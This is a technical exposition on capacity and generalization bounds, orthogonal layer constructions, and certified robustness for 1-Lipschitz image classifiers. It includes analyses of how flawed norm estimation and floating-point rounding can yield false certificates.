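A second argument for large margins, which came with support vector machines, is that they should lead to few errors on new data. Learning theory makes this precise by counting how many points a class of scores can label in every possible way. If a class can fit any labels on a set of points, then fitting the labels of some gives no reason to trust its predictions on the rest. A class shatters a set of N points at margin m if, for each of the 2^N ways to label them, it contains a score whose output margin is at least m at every point. The size of the largest set it shatters is its capacity at margin m, known as the fat-shattering dimension.

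Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Margin in Abstract Spaces*, state how many examples are needed. Suppose some score in the class classifies all the data with margin m. For the classes considered here, the best learning algorithm then needs a number of examples proportional to

(capacity + log(1/δ)) / ε

to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For linear scores the capacity has a bound without any dimension in it. Take scores w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most R, and suppose the class shatters N points at margin m. For every choice of labels y_i, some w has y_i w·x_i ≥ m at every point. Averaging over the points gives

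m ≤ w·(Σ y_i x_i) / N ≤ ‖Σ y_i x_i‖ / N.

Now choose the labels by coin flips. In the squared length of the sum, the products of different terms average to zero, which leaves Σ‖x_i‖², at most NR². Some choice of labels therefore makes the sum no longer than R√N. It follows that m ≤ R/√N, or

N ≤ (R/m)².

The capacity is at most the squared radius of the data divided by the squared margin, regardless of the input dimension.

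In Proposition 6, Béthune and colleagues calculate the corresponding capacity for 1-Lipschitz functions that give no answer when |f(x)| is below m. Two points with opposite labels need scores that differ by at least 2m, so they must be at least 2m apart. In a shattered set, this applies to every pair, because some labelling gives the two points opposite labels. Conversely, if all the points are at least 2m apart, the function equal to half the difference between the distances to the two classes fits every labelling with margin m. The capacity is therefore the largest number of points that fit in the input region while staying at least 2m apart, as Ashlagi and colleagues also prove.

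The published limits in Proposition 6 are (1/m)^d and (3/m)^d, multiplied by the volume of the input region relative to a unit ball, where d is the number of input values. These limits apply to points m apart, but the proof requires points 2m apart. Capacity still grows exponentially with d, but the numbers change. For a unit ball and m = 0.1, the points must be at least 0.2 apart. Once no further point fits, balls of radius 0.2 around the points cover the unit ball, so there are at least 5^d points. Balls of radius 0.1 around the points do not overlap and lie inside a ball of radius 1.1, so there are at most 11^d points.

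| Capacity at margin 0.1 in a unit ball | 2 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scores with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | 25 to 121 | about 10^2147 to 10^3199 |

The unit vectors along the 3,072 coordinate axes are all √2, or about 1.41, apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function can give them any labels with a margin of 0.7. At that margin, linear scores can shatter at most two points. The linear proof relied on the products x_i·x_j averaging out, and these products have no counterpart in the Banach space of von Luxburg and Bousquet. Their construction keeps the hyperplane and the margin but loses the dimension-free guarantee.

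### What a margin guarantees without further assumptions

With infinitely many dimensions, the unit ball contains infinitely many axis vectors, so the capacity of the 1-Lipschitz functions at margin 0.7 is infinite and no amount of data is enough to learn them. The capacity of linear scores is still at most (R/m)². Earlier work had shown that the 1-Lipschitz functions on a space are learnable at every margin if the space is totally bounded, which means that finitely many balls of any chosen radius can cover it. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary.

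They also looked for guarantees that hold in every metric space, and found that simpler classes have such a guarantee when the margin is large enough. Their first example is a rule that labels points within distance r of a centre c as positive and points farther than R from c as negative, with no data in between. If R is more than 3r, these rules cannot shatter even two points. Labelling both points positive requires a centre within r of each, so the points are at most 2r apart. Labelling one positive and the other negative requires a centre within r of the first and more than R from the second, so the points are more than R − r apart, which is more than 2r and contradicts the first bound. For R below 3r, there are spaces in which the rules shatter sets of any size.

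The same thing happens with weighted sums of distances to fixed points, where the absolute weights add up to at most 1. In a space of diameter 1, these functions are learnable at any margin above 1/3, but below 1/3 there are spaces where they are not. No two-class problem in such a space can have a margin above 1/2, because opposite examples would have to be more than 1 apart. The guarantee that holds in every such space therefore covers only problems in which the closest opposite examples are at least two thirds as far apart as the two most distant points in the space. Photographs of cats and dogs would probably not meet this condition.

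Ashlagi and colleagues show that not every useful margin guarantee can be obtained by mapping the data into a suitable space and using linear scores there. In any Banach space where linear scores are learnable, capacity grows no faster than some power of 1/m, where m is the margin. They construct a class that is learnable at every margin but has no such representation, because its capacity grows like e^(1/m).

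### What survives for images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 values, so a capacity of 10^2147 gives no useful guarantee against overfitting. Béthune and colleagues conclude from Proposition 6 that a 1-Lipschitz network can be arbitrarily large without risk of overfitting if the margin is chosen well. For images, this holds only with training sets far larger than any that could exist. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. A large capacity means that the Lipschitz constant and the margin do not prevent overfitting, but a network may still avoid it on real labels.

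The capacity depends on the region where inputs occur, however, and photographs fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, measured the size of that region by its doubling dimension. A set has doubling dimension k if 2^k balls of half the radius are always enough to cover the part of the set inside any ball. For a full Euclidean space this is proportional to the number of coordinates, but for data on a curve or a smooth surface it is small. They proved that the capacity of 1-Lipschitz functions at margin m is at most

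(diameter / m)^k.

With a diameter of 2 and m = 0.1, the capacity limit is 400 for k = 2, 3.2 million for k = 5 and about 10^13 for k = 10. If the number of examples needed is roughly capacity/ε, then 50,000 images and a target error ε of 10% allow a capacity of 5,000, which corresponds to a doubling dimension of less than 3. Photographs vary in more dimensions than that through pose, lighting and background alone. The error bound that Gottlieb and colleagues published is even weaker because it uses the capacity at one sixteenth of the margin, which raises the limit for k = 2 from 400 to about 100,000.

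Gottlieb and colleagues' analysis gives a stronger guarantee for problems of truly low dimension. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the classical bound on the excess error falls only as n^(−1/(k+1)) with n examples. They showed that if the classes do not overlap, the error falls almost as fast as 1/n once n exceeds roughly (L·diameter)^k. The dimension k no longer slows the rate, but it determines how many examples are needed before the fast rate begins. With fewer examples, the nearest-neighbour rule keeps a constant error rate on some distributions.

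Von Luxburg and Bousquet recommend another solution, which is to use a smaller class of functions. They calculated that for weighted sums of distances, with a limit on the total weight, the complexity term in the error bound shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of input values. A Lipschitz network can also represent only some Lipschitz functions, so the capacity of the full class may greatly overstate what a given network can fit.

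### Training loss approaches test loss at an unknown speed

Béthune and colleagues prove a second result on new data, Proposition 4, which needs no margin. It assumes a bounded input region, a fixed Lipschitz constant L and a loss that is itself Lipschitz in the score, as cross-entropy and the hinge loss are. Under these assumptions, as the number of training examples grows, the lowest training loss that an L-Lipschitz function can reach converges to the lowest expected loss that such a function can reach on new data.

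The proof shows that the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all L-Lipschitz functions vanishes as the sample grows. On a bounded region, a finite list of functions approximates all the relevant ones to any chosen accuracy, and the gap for each function on the list vanishes by the law of large numbers. The proposition gives no rate because this argument works however long the list is. Von Luxburg and Bousquet quote a classical estimate that the logarithm of the list's length grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the input region, a number that is exponential in d.

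Von Luxburg and Bousquet had already worked out how slow the convergence can be. They took two random samples of n points from the same distribution and considered the largest difference in average score that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce between them. This is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the samples, which is the average distance between paired points when the samples are matched as closely as possible. For data spread over a cube with d ≥ 3 dimensions, it shrinks as n^(−1/d), and no analysis can improve this rate. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and about 10^925 times as many in 3,072. Even two big samples lie far apart in a space that large, so a Lipschitz function can score one high and the other low.

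Proposition 4 is also about loss, and accuracy can behave quite differently. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz function gives every training example a score of 0.01 on the correct side, and gives new examples scores of the same size, half of them on the wrong side. With τ = 1, the training loss (0.688) and test loss (0.693) are almost equal, although training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 50%. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that at m = 0 the capacity is infinite, and training error need not converge to test error however large the training set is.

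They contrast Proposition 4 with unconstrained networks, which can have a training loss near zero and an arbitrarily high test loss, however many training examples there are. The result for unconstrained networks lets the network grow with the data, and they concede that it no longer applies once the architecture's size is limited. Since any one network has a fixed size, the contrast is weaker in practice than in theory.

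In one experiment, convolutional networks were trained on 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Raising the temperature τ has the same effect on a 1-Lipschitz network as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant L. At low temperatures, training and validation accuracy were close even with few examples, but both levelled off at a modest value. At higher temperatures, the networks needed more examples to close the gap between the two. The unconstrained network overfitted severely. This trend agrees with the theory, but the gap at low temperatures is small partly because the networks fit the training set poorly.

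### Bounds that look at the weights

A bound has to use more than L and m to be useful for images. Béthune and colleagues' Proposition 7 also uses the architecture. It covers 1-Lipschitz networks with GroupSort2 activations, which sort the values of neurons in pairs. Each pair has two possible orders, so the network divides the input space into pieces on which its score is linear. The proof uses the number of pieces to bound the capacity. For k neurons and d inputs, the bound is of order (d + 1)·2^k and requires no margin. With 3,072 inputs and only 100 neurons, it is about 4 × 10^33. Béthune and colleagues call the bound preliminary and expect that others can strengthen it.

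Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) used the sizes of the weights instead, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Their bound on the test error has two main parts. The first is the share of training examples with an output margin below some chosen m. The second, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

(B / √n) · (product of the layers' Lipschitz constants) / m · (correction factor),

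where B is the typical length of an input. The middle fraction is the inverse of the certified radius, up to a constant, if L is the product over the layers. The same ratio of margin to slope that certifies robustness therefore appears in a guarantee about new data, and the dimension is no longer in an exponent.

The correction factor measures how much of each weight matrix is in use, and it can be large. For eight layers with orthogonal 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the product of the Lipschitz constants is 1, but the correction factor is 1,000 · 8^1.5, or about 22,600, if the weights are measured from zero. With B = 1, n = 50,000 and m = 0.1, the second part of the bound is about 1,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is still uninformative, though it is far smaller than one based on a capacity of 10^2147.

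A bound too loose to guarantee anything could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly by how well they generalise. Bartlett and colleagues found encouraging evidence of this when they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The Lipschitz product divided by the margin tracked the gap between training and test error, and it was much larger for random labels.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that bounds of this type can increase as the training set grows, even though the test error falls. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures. A bound based on the product of the layers' norms correlated strongly and negatively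 with generalisation, meaning that networks with worse bounds tended to do better on new data. A practitioner would need to rank networks that all learned real labels, which is harder than telling real labels from random ones because the differences are much smaller.

Margins were better predictors when measured as distances. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, estimated how far training examples lie from the decision boundary, both in input space and in the spaces formed by the hidden layers. Statistics of these distances predicted the gap between training and test accuracy very well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Good predictions required several layers and the whole distribution of distances, and the smallest margin was a poor substitute. This fits the five-point example, where one outlier determines the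 smallest margin, which therefore gives little information about the other four points.

These comparisons used unconstrained networks, in which the product of the layers' norms varies from one network to the next and can be many times larger than the true Lipschitz constant. In networks with orthogonal layers the product is always 1, so it cannot affect their ranking, and any differences in predicted test error must come from the margins and the correction factor.

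## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and what they can classify

In the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, overestimating the Lipschitz constant caused nearly all of the gap between the certificates and the attacks. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by choosing layers whose constants they know before training.

### Why an ordinary network's constant is hard to find

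The most common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each one. Each piece corresponds to one pattern of neurons being on or off. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the length of its steepest gradient on any piece. A network of 100 neurons has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30. Many never occur for any input, but every known method for finding the steepest gradient among the rest may take exponentially long.

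An alternative that takes little compute is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The product is an upper bound on the network's constant because each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its own factor. The bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

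Suppose a network has two layers with a ReLU in between. The first matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, and the second matrix multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Both spectral norms are 2, so the product bound is 4. But the factors cancel in each coordinate, so the network only replaces negative coordinates with zero, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten copies in a row also have a constant of 1, but their product bound is 4^10, or about a million.

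Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm lowers the product bound to 1, but the true constant also falls, to 0.25 for each copy and about one millionth for ten copies, so the mismatch remains. The certificates would be valid but tiny, because the score would hardly vary between inputs. Béthune and colleagues note that naively stacking layers normalised this way makes the gradients vanish during training.

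### Keeping the weights orthogonal

The mismatch disappears if every layer stretches all directions equally. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖²,

and it preserves the length of every vector. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions, but it can preserve lengths in the remaining ones, and its constant is still 1.

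An ordinary training step almost always destroys this property. One remedy is to repair the matrix afterwards with an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Its simplest version repeats the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step changes every singular value σ of the matrix (its stretch factors along perpendicular directions) to σ(3 − σ²)/2. In the example above, the normalised matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.25. The first stays at 1, and the second goes to 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and 0.9996 in six steps. Small values grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per step, but once a value is close to 1, each step roughly squares its distance from 1. A singular value of zero stays at zero. Large ones can diverge (3 goes to −9), so programs first divide the matrix by its spectral norm.

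Stopping early keeps the certificate valid, because the formula never turns a value between 0 and 1 into one greater than 1. The layer is then less steep than it could be in some directions, which reduces the certified radius.

Brau and colleagues show that a Björck step is equivalent to a gradient step, with a suitable step size, on a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse and colleagues, 2017) added a penalty of this kind to training. Because training must also reduce the classification loss, the weights end up only close to orthogonal, and the Lipschitz bound of 1 is not guaranteed.

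Another approach is to train a free matrix θ and compute an orthogonal one from it. The difference B = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Bᵀ = −B, and the Cayley map turns it into

W = (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹.

Transposing W swaps the plus and minus signs, so every factor in WᵀW cancels with its inverse, leaving I. In two dimensions, let B have −b in its upper right corner and b in its lower left. W then rotates the plane by 2·arctan(b/2), which is 90 degrees for b = 2. No finite b gives 180 degrees because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the Cayley map cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. This also rules out all reflections. The matrix exponential, exp(B) = I + B + ½B² + …, rotates the plane by b radians, so it can reach 180 degrees, but it cannot produce reflections either.

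With either map, the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any θ the optimiser chooses. After training, a program can compute W once and store it, so a dense layer takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. During training, the program must evaluate the map and its gradient at every step, and the Cayley map requires a matrix inverse.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, remove the free matrix and move W directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. Each update has the following steps:

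- Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to W.
- Remove the part of the gradient that would take W off the orthogonal set.
- Form a small skew-symmetric matrix A from the rest, using the learning rate and running averages of past gradients.
- Replace W by W·exp(A). Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too.

Because the learning rate is small, A is small, and a few terms of the exponential series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use only I + A + ½A². This approximation stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over updates, so once per pass through the data they replace W by the nearest orthogonal matrix. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications to an update, and they used it to train networks with more than a billion parameters.

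Convolutions, the usual layers for images, are harder to constrain because the same small set of weights acts at every position. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and the Cayley map can make each of those matrices orthogonal. Each layer then needs two Fourier transforms, even after training. Béthune and colleagues instead tried a construction based on a truncated exponential series and measured Lipschitz constants above 1. They went back to a method that keeps the bound but does not make the convolutions exactly orthogonal.

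The constraint can also severely limit convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a wrap-around convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore has no learned convolutions, and instead shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

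### Activations that preserve the gradient's length

Even with orthogonal weights, the activations can flatten the score. The ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope is zero where its input is negative. Suppose every linear layer has a norm of at most 1 and the score has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. Then no layer can shorten the change that a small step in the input produces. A ReLU shortens it whenever it sets a changing value to zero, so every ReLU whose input varies must always be on. But a ReLU that is always on returns its input unchanged, so the whole network is linear. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved this in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2019).

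The absolute value |x| has a slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero and is not linear, so no ReLU network whose layers each have norm at most 1 can represent it. The usual construction, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two layers of norm √2. Dividing both by √2 to meet the limit gives ½|x|, which has half the slope.

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the neurons' values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector and of its gradient. With groups of two, |x| takes three steps:

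- The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2.
- Sorting gives (−|x|, |x|)/√2.
- The second layer adds the two values with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2, and the result is |x|.

Orthogonal layers and sorting activations both have a norm of exactly 1. A network built from them also keeps the gradient from exploding or shrinking as it passes backwards through the layers.

### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

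Attention, the central operation of transformers, doesn't fit this scheme. It takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so the factors that multiply the input depend on the input itself.

A small example shows why no global bound exists. With three one-number tokens, 0, s and −s, and all learned weights set to 1, the output for the first token is 0. If we move that token slightly away from 0, its output changes at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. This slope grows without limit as s increases, so the global Lipschitz constant is infinite. If inputs stay within a fixed range, the slope is bounded, but the bound grows quickly with that range.

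Brau and colleagues review several replacements for dot-product attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) based the weights on squared distances between tokens instead of products, which makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence grows. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides by the spread of a token's values, so its slope grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues borrowed other design ideas from transformers but left out attention for this reason.

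### When the computed constant is too small

A certificate is valid only if it doesn't underestimate the Lipschitz constant in its denominator. Many programs compute spectral norms by power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The program then estimates the norm as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Since M stretches no vector by more than its norm, the estimate can be too small but never too large.

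For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1 and a starting vector of (1, 3), power iteration gives successive estimates of 1.14, 1.71, 1.97 and 1.998 for the largest singular value. Stopping at the first estimate would inflate the certified radius by 75%. Starting from (0, 1) would give an estimate of 1 at every step, although a random start makes this very unlikely.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M by MᵀM, which squares the singular values, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries and undoes the earlier squaring. For the same matrix, its successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) implements it in a certification program and proves with a program verifier that the code never underestimates the norm.

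They also found the flaw behind the false MNIST certificates at a radius of 1.58. The program, from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), used power iteration, rescaling a vector to length 1 at each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing by it. When the weights are very small, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length itself, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate comes out too low.

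To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The program then certified almost every test image, but an attack found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the 10,000. The cause was therefore a programming error in the rescaling, which running power iteration for longer would not have fixed.

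On honestly trained networks, the underestimate seems to matter little. The verified program certified 95.74% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3, and the unverified one certified 95.76%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 0.3 points. The verified program used exact fractions, so computing its bounds for CIFAR-10 took 19 hours. Björck steps give dense layers some further protection. The formula σ(3 − σ²)/2 maps any singular value up to 2 to a value between −1 and 1, so a single step is enough to correct the layer even if its norm was initially underestimated by as much as half.

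Even an exact Lipschitz constant is not quite enough to certify robustness, because computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that the rounded computation is not a Lipschitz function, since rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. On three normally trained networks, he searched for pairs of ordinary images that refuted a certificate at the standard radii and found none. He found counterexamples with specially constructed inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

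An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel and the Lipschitz constant stays the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, a search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. In a similar CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false. Murray fixes this by keeping the exact Lipschitz constant and requiring an extra margin that covers the largest possible rounding error.

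### Can a 1-Lipschitz network have any decision boundary?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) that Lipschitz-based methods "suffer from some representational limitations" that may keep them from performing better or handling harder problems. Béthune and colleagues quote this passage and dispute it for classification. They accept that a 1-Lipschitz function cannot fit steep numerical targets, but argue that a classifier only needs to output the right sign or give the correct class the highest score.

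Their first argument is the rescaling described earlier. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves every decision unchanged. In a ReLU network, we can also rescale layer by layer, because dividing every weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases to match only multiplies the final scores by a positive number. For example, a norm-limited ReLU network cannot represent |x| − 1, but it can represent ½|x| − ½, which is positive for exactly the same inputs.

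A network rescaled to meet a slope limit may certify a radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary. At x = 3, the nearest boundary point is 1, so the true distance is 2. The sorting network for |x| − 1 certifies this full distance, but ½|x| − ½ certifies a radius of only 1. In deeper networks such losses can multiply. The rescaling argument therefore shows that limiting the slope rules out no classifications, but the rescaled network's certificates may be useless. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary network, dividing by the true constant would have left certificates about half as large as the perturbations that the attack found. Dividing by the bound they could compute made the certificates far smaller.

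The second argument addresses the certificates. Proposition 1 of Béthune and colleagues starts from any two-class classifier on a bounded set of inputs, provided that the inputs of each class form a closed set (one that contains its own edge). On a bounded set, this means that there is a gap between the classes. They place the boundary at all points equally far from both classes and define f(x) as the distance from x to that boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. This is the signed distance function, and it is 1-Lipschitz for the following reasons:

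- If x and y are on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − y‖, by the triangle inequality.
- If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z. The two scores then differ by at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖, which is ‖x − y‖.

Moving straight towards the nearest boundary point lowers the distance at a rate of 1, so the slope is 1 almost everywhere. The boundary can be arbitrarily jagged, since the constraint limits only how fast the score grows away from it. In the earlier five-point example, with the boundary at −1.5, the signed distance function certifies the true distance of 4.5 at the point 3. Von Luxburg and Bousquet's difference of distances had the same boundary but certified only 2.5 there.

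Béthune and colleagues also conclude from this construction that no classifier with the same error rate as the most accurate possible classifier has better certificates than that classifier's signed distance function f (Corollary 2). f also gives the shortest adversarial perturbation in a single step, −f(x)·∇f(x). Nobody can write f down for real data, because the most accurate classifier is unknown. For more than two classes, they set the correct class's score to the distance to the boundary and the other scores to zero. The decisions are again exact, but the standard certificate divides this distance by √2 and so covers only 71% of it.

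### From functions to networks

Corollary 1 states that if the two classes are more than ε apart, some 1-Lipschitz network makes no errors. The signed distance function has an absolute value of at least ε/2 at every data point, so a network that approximates it with an error below ε/2 gets every sign right. Showing that such a network exists requires a theorem that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

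Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Their proof builds complicated functions from simple ones, using the fact that the maximum or minimum of two sorting networks' outputs can itself be computed by a sorting network. But the theorem assumes limits on the length of each row in the first weight matrix and on the sum of absolute weights in each row of the later ones. The networks that people train have orthogonal weights instead, because these work best in practice, and Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that no equivalent proof exists for them. They add that neither they nor Anil and colleagues have found a 1-Lipschitz function that orthogonal sorting networks could not approximate.

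ReLU networks can regain the lost slope through a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In one dimension, for example, the layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has a slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU activations can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded closed set.

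Béthune and colleagues had earlier avoided residual connections as potentially harmful, because averaging a layer's input with its output loses slope whenever the two change in different directions. The layer above subtracts instead of averaging and keeps a slope of 1, so this objection does not apply to it.

Brau and colleagues know of no approximation theorem for functions with several outputs, such as the vector of scores computed by a classifier with more than two classes. A designer could train a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, but the certified radius would then be the output margin divided by 2 rather than √2, about 29% smaller for the same margin.

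### What the experiments add

Béthune and colleagues tested orthogonal sorting networks on a finely detailed boundary, the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake (a fractal curve with ever smaller spikes). A network with five layers of 128 neurons closely approximated the signed distance to this curve. But it was trained on the correct distances at 160,000 points in the plane, and nobody has such distances for photographs.

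Their other test used random labels on CIFAR-100. The network had no distances to copy and could fit the labels only by memorising them. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons and a normalised output layer. They trained it with two losses, cross-entropy and the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss, which is the hinge loss plus a term that rewards larger output margins.

| Random labels | Cross-entropy | HKR |
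|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Certified on training images at 36/255 | 38.2% | 91% |
| Certified on training images at 72/255 | 2.1% | 19% |
| Validation accuracy | 1% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not stop a network from fitting complicated labels. It also goes further than the rescaling argument, because training found the network and, with the HKR loss, most of the certificates were large enough to be useful. The reported Lipschitz bound of 1.002 came from power iteration, so it is strictly an estimate, but a small error in it would hardly change the result.

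The certificates in this experiment measure how far apart the training images are. Two correctly classified images with different labels can both have a certified radius of 36/255 only if they are at least 72/255 (about 0.28) apart, whether or not the labels make sense. On new images the certified accuracy was zero. The validation accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. No classifier could do better on random labels, so this is not evidence of a weakness in 1-Lipschitz networks, but it does mean that the experiment cannot be used to judge how well they learn real classes.

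Finding a network that is both accurate and certifiable on real images is harder than proving that one exists. Tobler and colleagues trained a dense ReLU network for certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and reached only 57.7% accuracy, about 30 points below the best Lipschitz-bounded networks they knew of. They suggest that dense ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this task. By the rescaling argument, a norm-limited ReLU network can make the same decisions as any more accurate ReLU network of the same size. So if capacity is the obstacle, the network can't make those decisions with a steep enough score.

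## How the loss moves a 1-Lipschitz network between accuracy and robustness

A 1-Lipschitz network can still learn many different functions, and the loss largely determines which one it learns. Béthune and colleagues describe two extremes. One function makes as few errors as possible and has the best certificates among functions with that error rate. The other has the largest average certificate, even if it makes many errors. Adjusting the parameters of common losses moves a network between the two.

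### The accurate extreme

The Bayes classifier always chooses the likelier class at each input, which gives the fewest errors but requires knowing the true class probabilities. The accurate extreme is this classifier's signed distance function, which by Corollary 2 has the best certificates of any classifier with the same error rate.

Among 1-Lipschitz functions with the lowest possible error rate, the signed distance function maximises the smallest robustness radius over all inputs. Other functions can have larger radii at individual inputs. For example, if a negative example is at −1 and a positive one at 1, a boundary at 0 gives both a radius of 1. A boundary at −0.5 also makes no errors and gives the positive example a radius of 1.5, but it reduces the negative example's radius to 0.5. If the classes touch or overlap, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary of every classifier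 with the lowest error rate. The smallest radius is then zero for all of these classifiers, so they are equally good by this criterion.

The most accurate classifier is not always the most robust one at a given radius. In the earlier five-point example, the boundary that misclassified one point classified the other four correctly with a radius of 2, while the error-free boundary achieved that radius on only two points.

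### The largest average certificate

For the other extreme, Béthune and colleagues define the mean certifiable robustness of a class as the average of y·f(x) over its examples, where f is 1-Lipschitz. A correct prediction adds its certificate |f(x)| to the average and a wrong one subtracts it, because they consider a confident error worse than an unsure one. For a single class the measure has no maximum, since a constant score can be as large as we like. They therefore add the values for the two classes, which gives

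E₊[f] − E₋[f],

where E₊ and E₋ are the averages over the positive and negative examples. Adding a constant to f does not change this difference.

The maximum of E₊[f] − E₋[f] over 1-Lipschitz functions f is the Wasserstein-1 distance W between the classes. Any plan for turning the positive class into the negative one moves each bit of probability from some point x to some point z. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, f(x) − f(z) is at most ‖x − z‖. Averaging over the plan shows that E₊[f] − E₋[f] is at most the average distance moved, which is W for the optimal plan, the one with the smallest average distance. A classical theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein says that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches this limit. Researchers call this function the critic, after the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones in a Wasserstein generative adversarial network. The critic's score must fall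 with slope 1 along the line from each x to the z that the optimal plan assigns to it.

The published equation (Property 2) also sets W equal to the minimum average of the loss −y·f(x), but this has the wrong sign and is off by a factor of two. If the classes are equally common, the average of y·f(x) over all examples is half the sum of the class averages, so the minimum loss is −W/2. Otherwise, there is no minimum. With 60% positive examples, adding a constant T to every score lowers the average loss by 0.6T − 0.4T = 0.2T, so the loss falls without limit as T grows and the classifier labels everything positive. The minimum loss is therefore related to W only when both classes are given the same weight.

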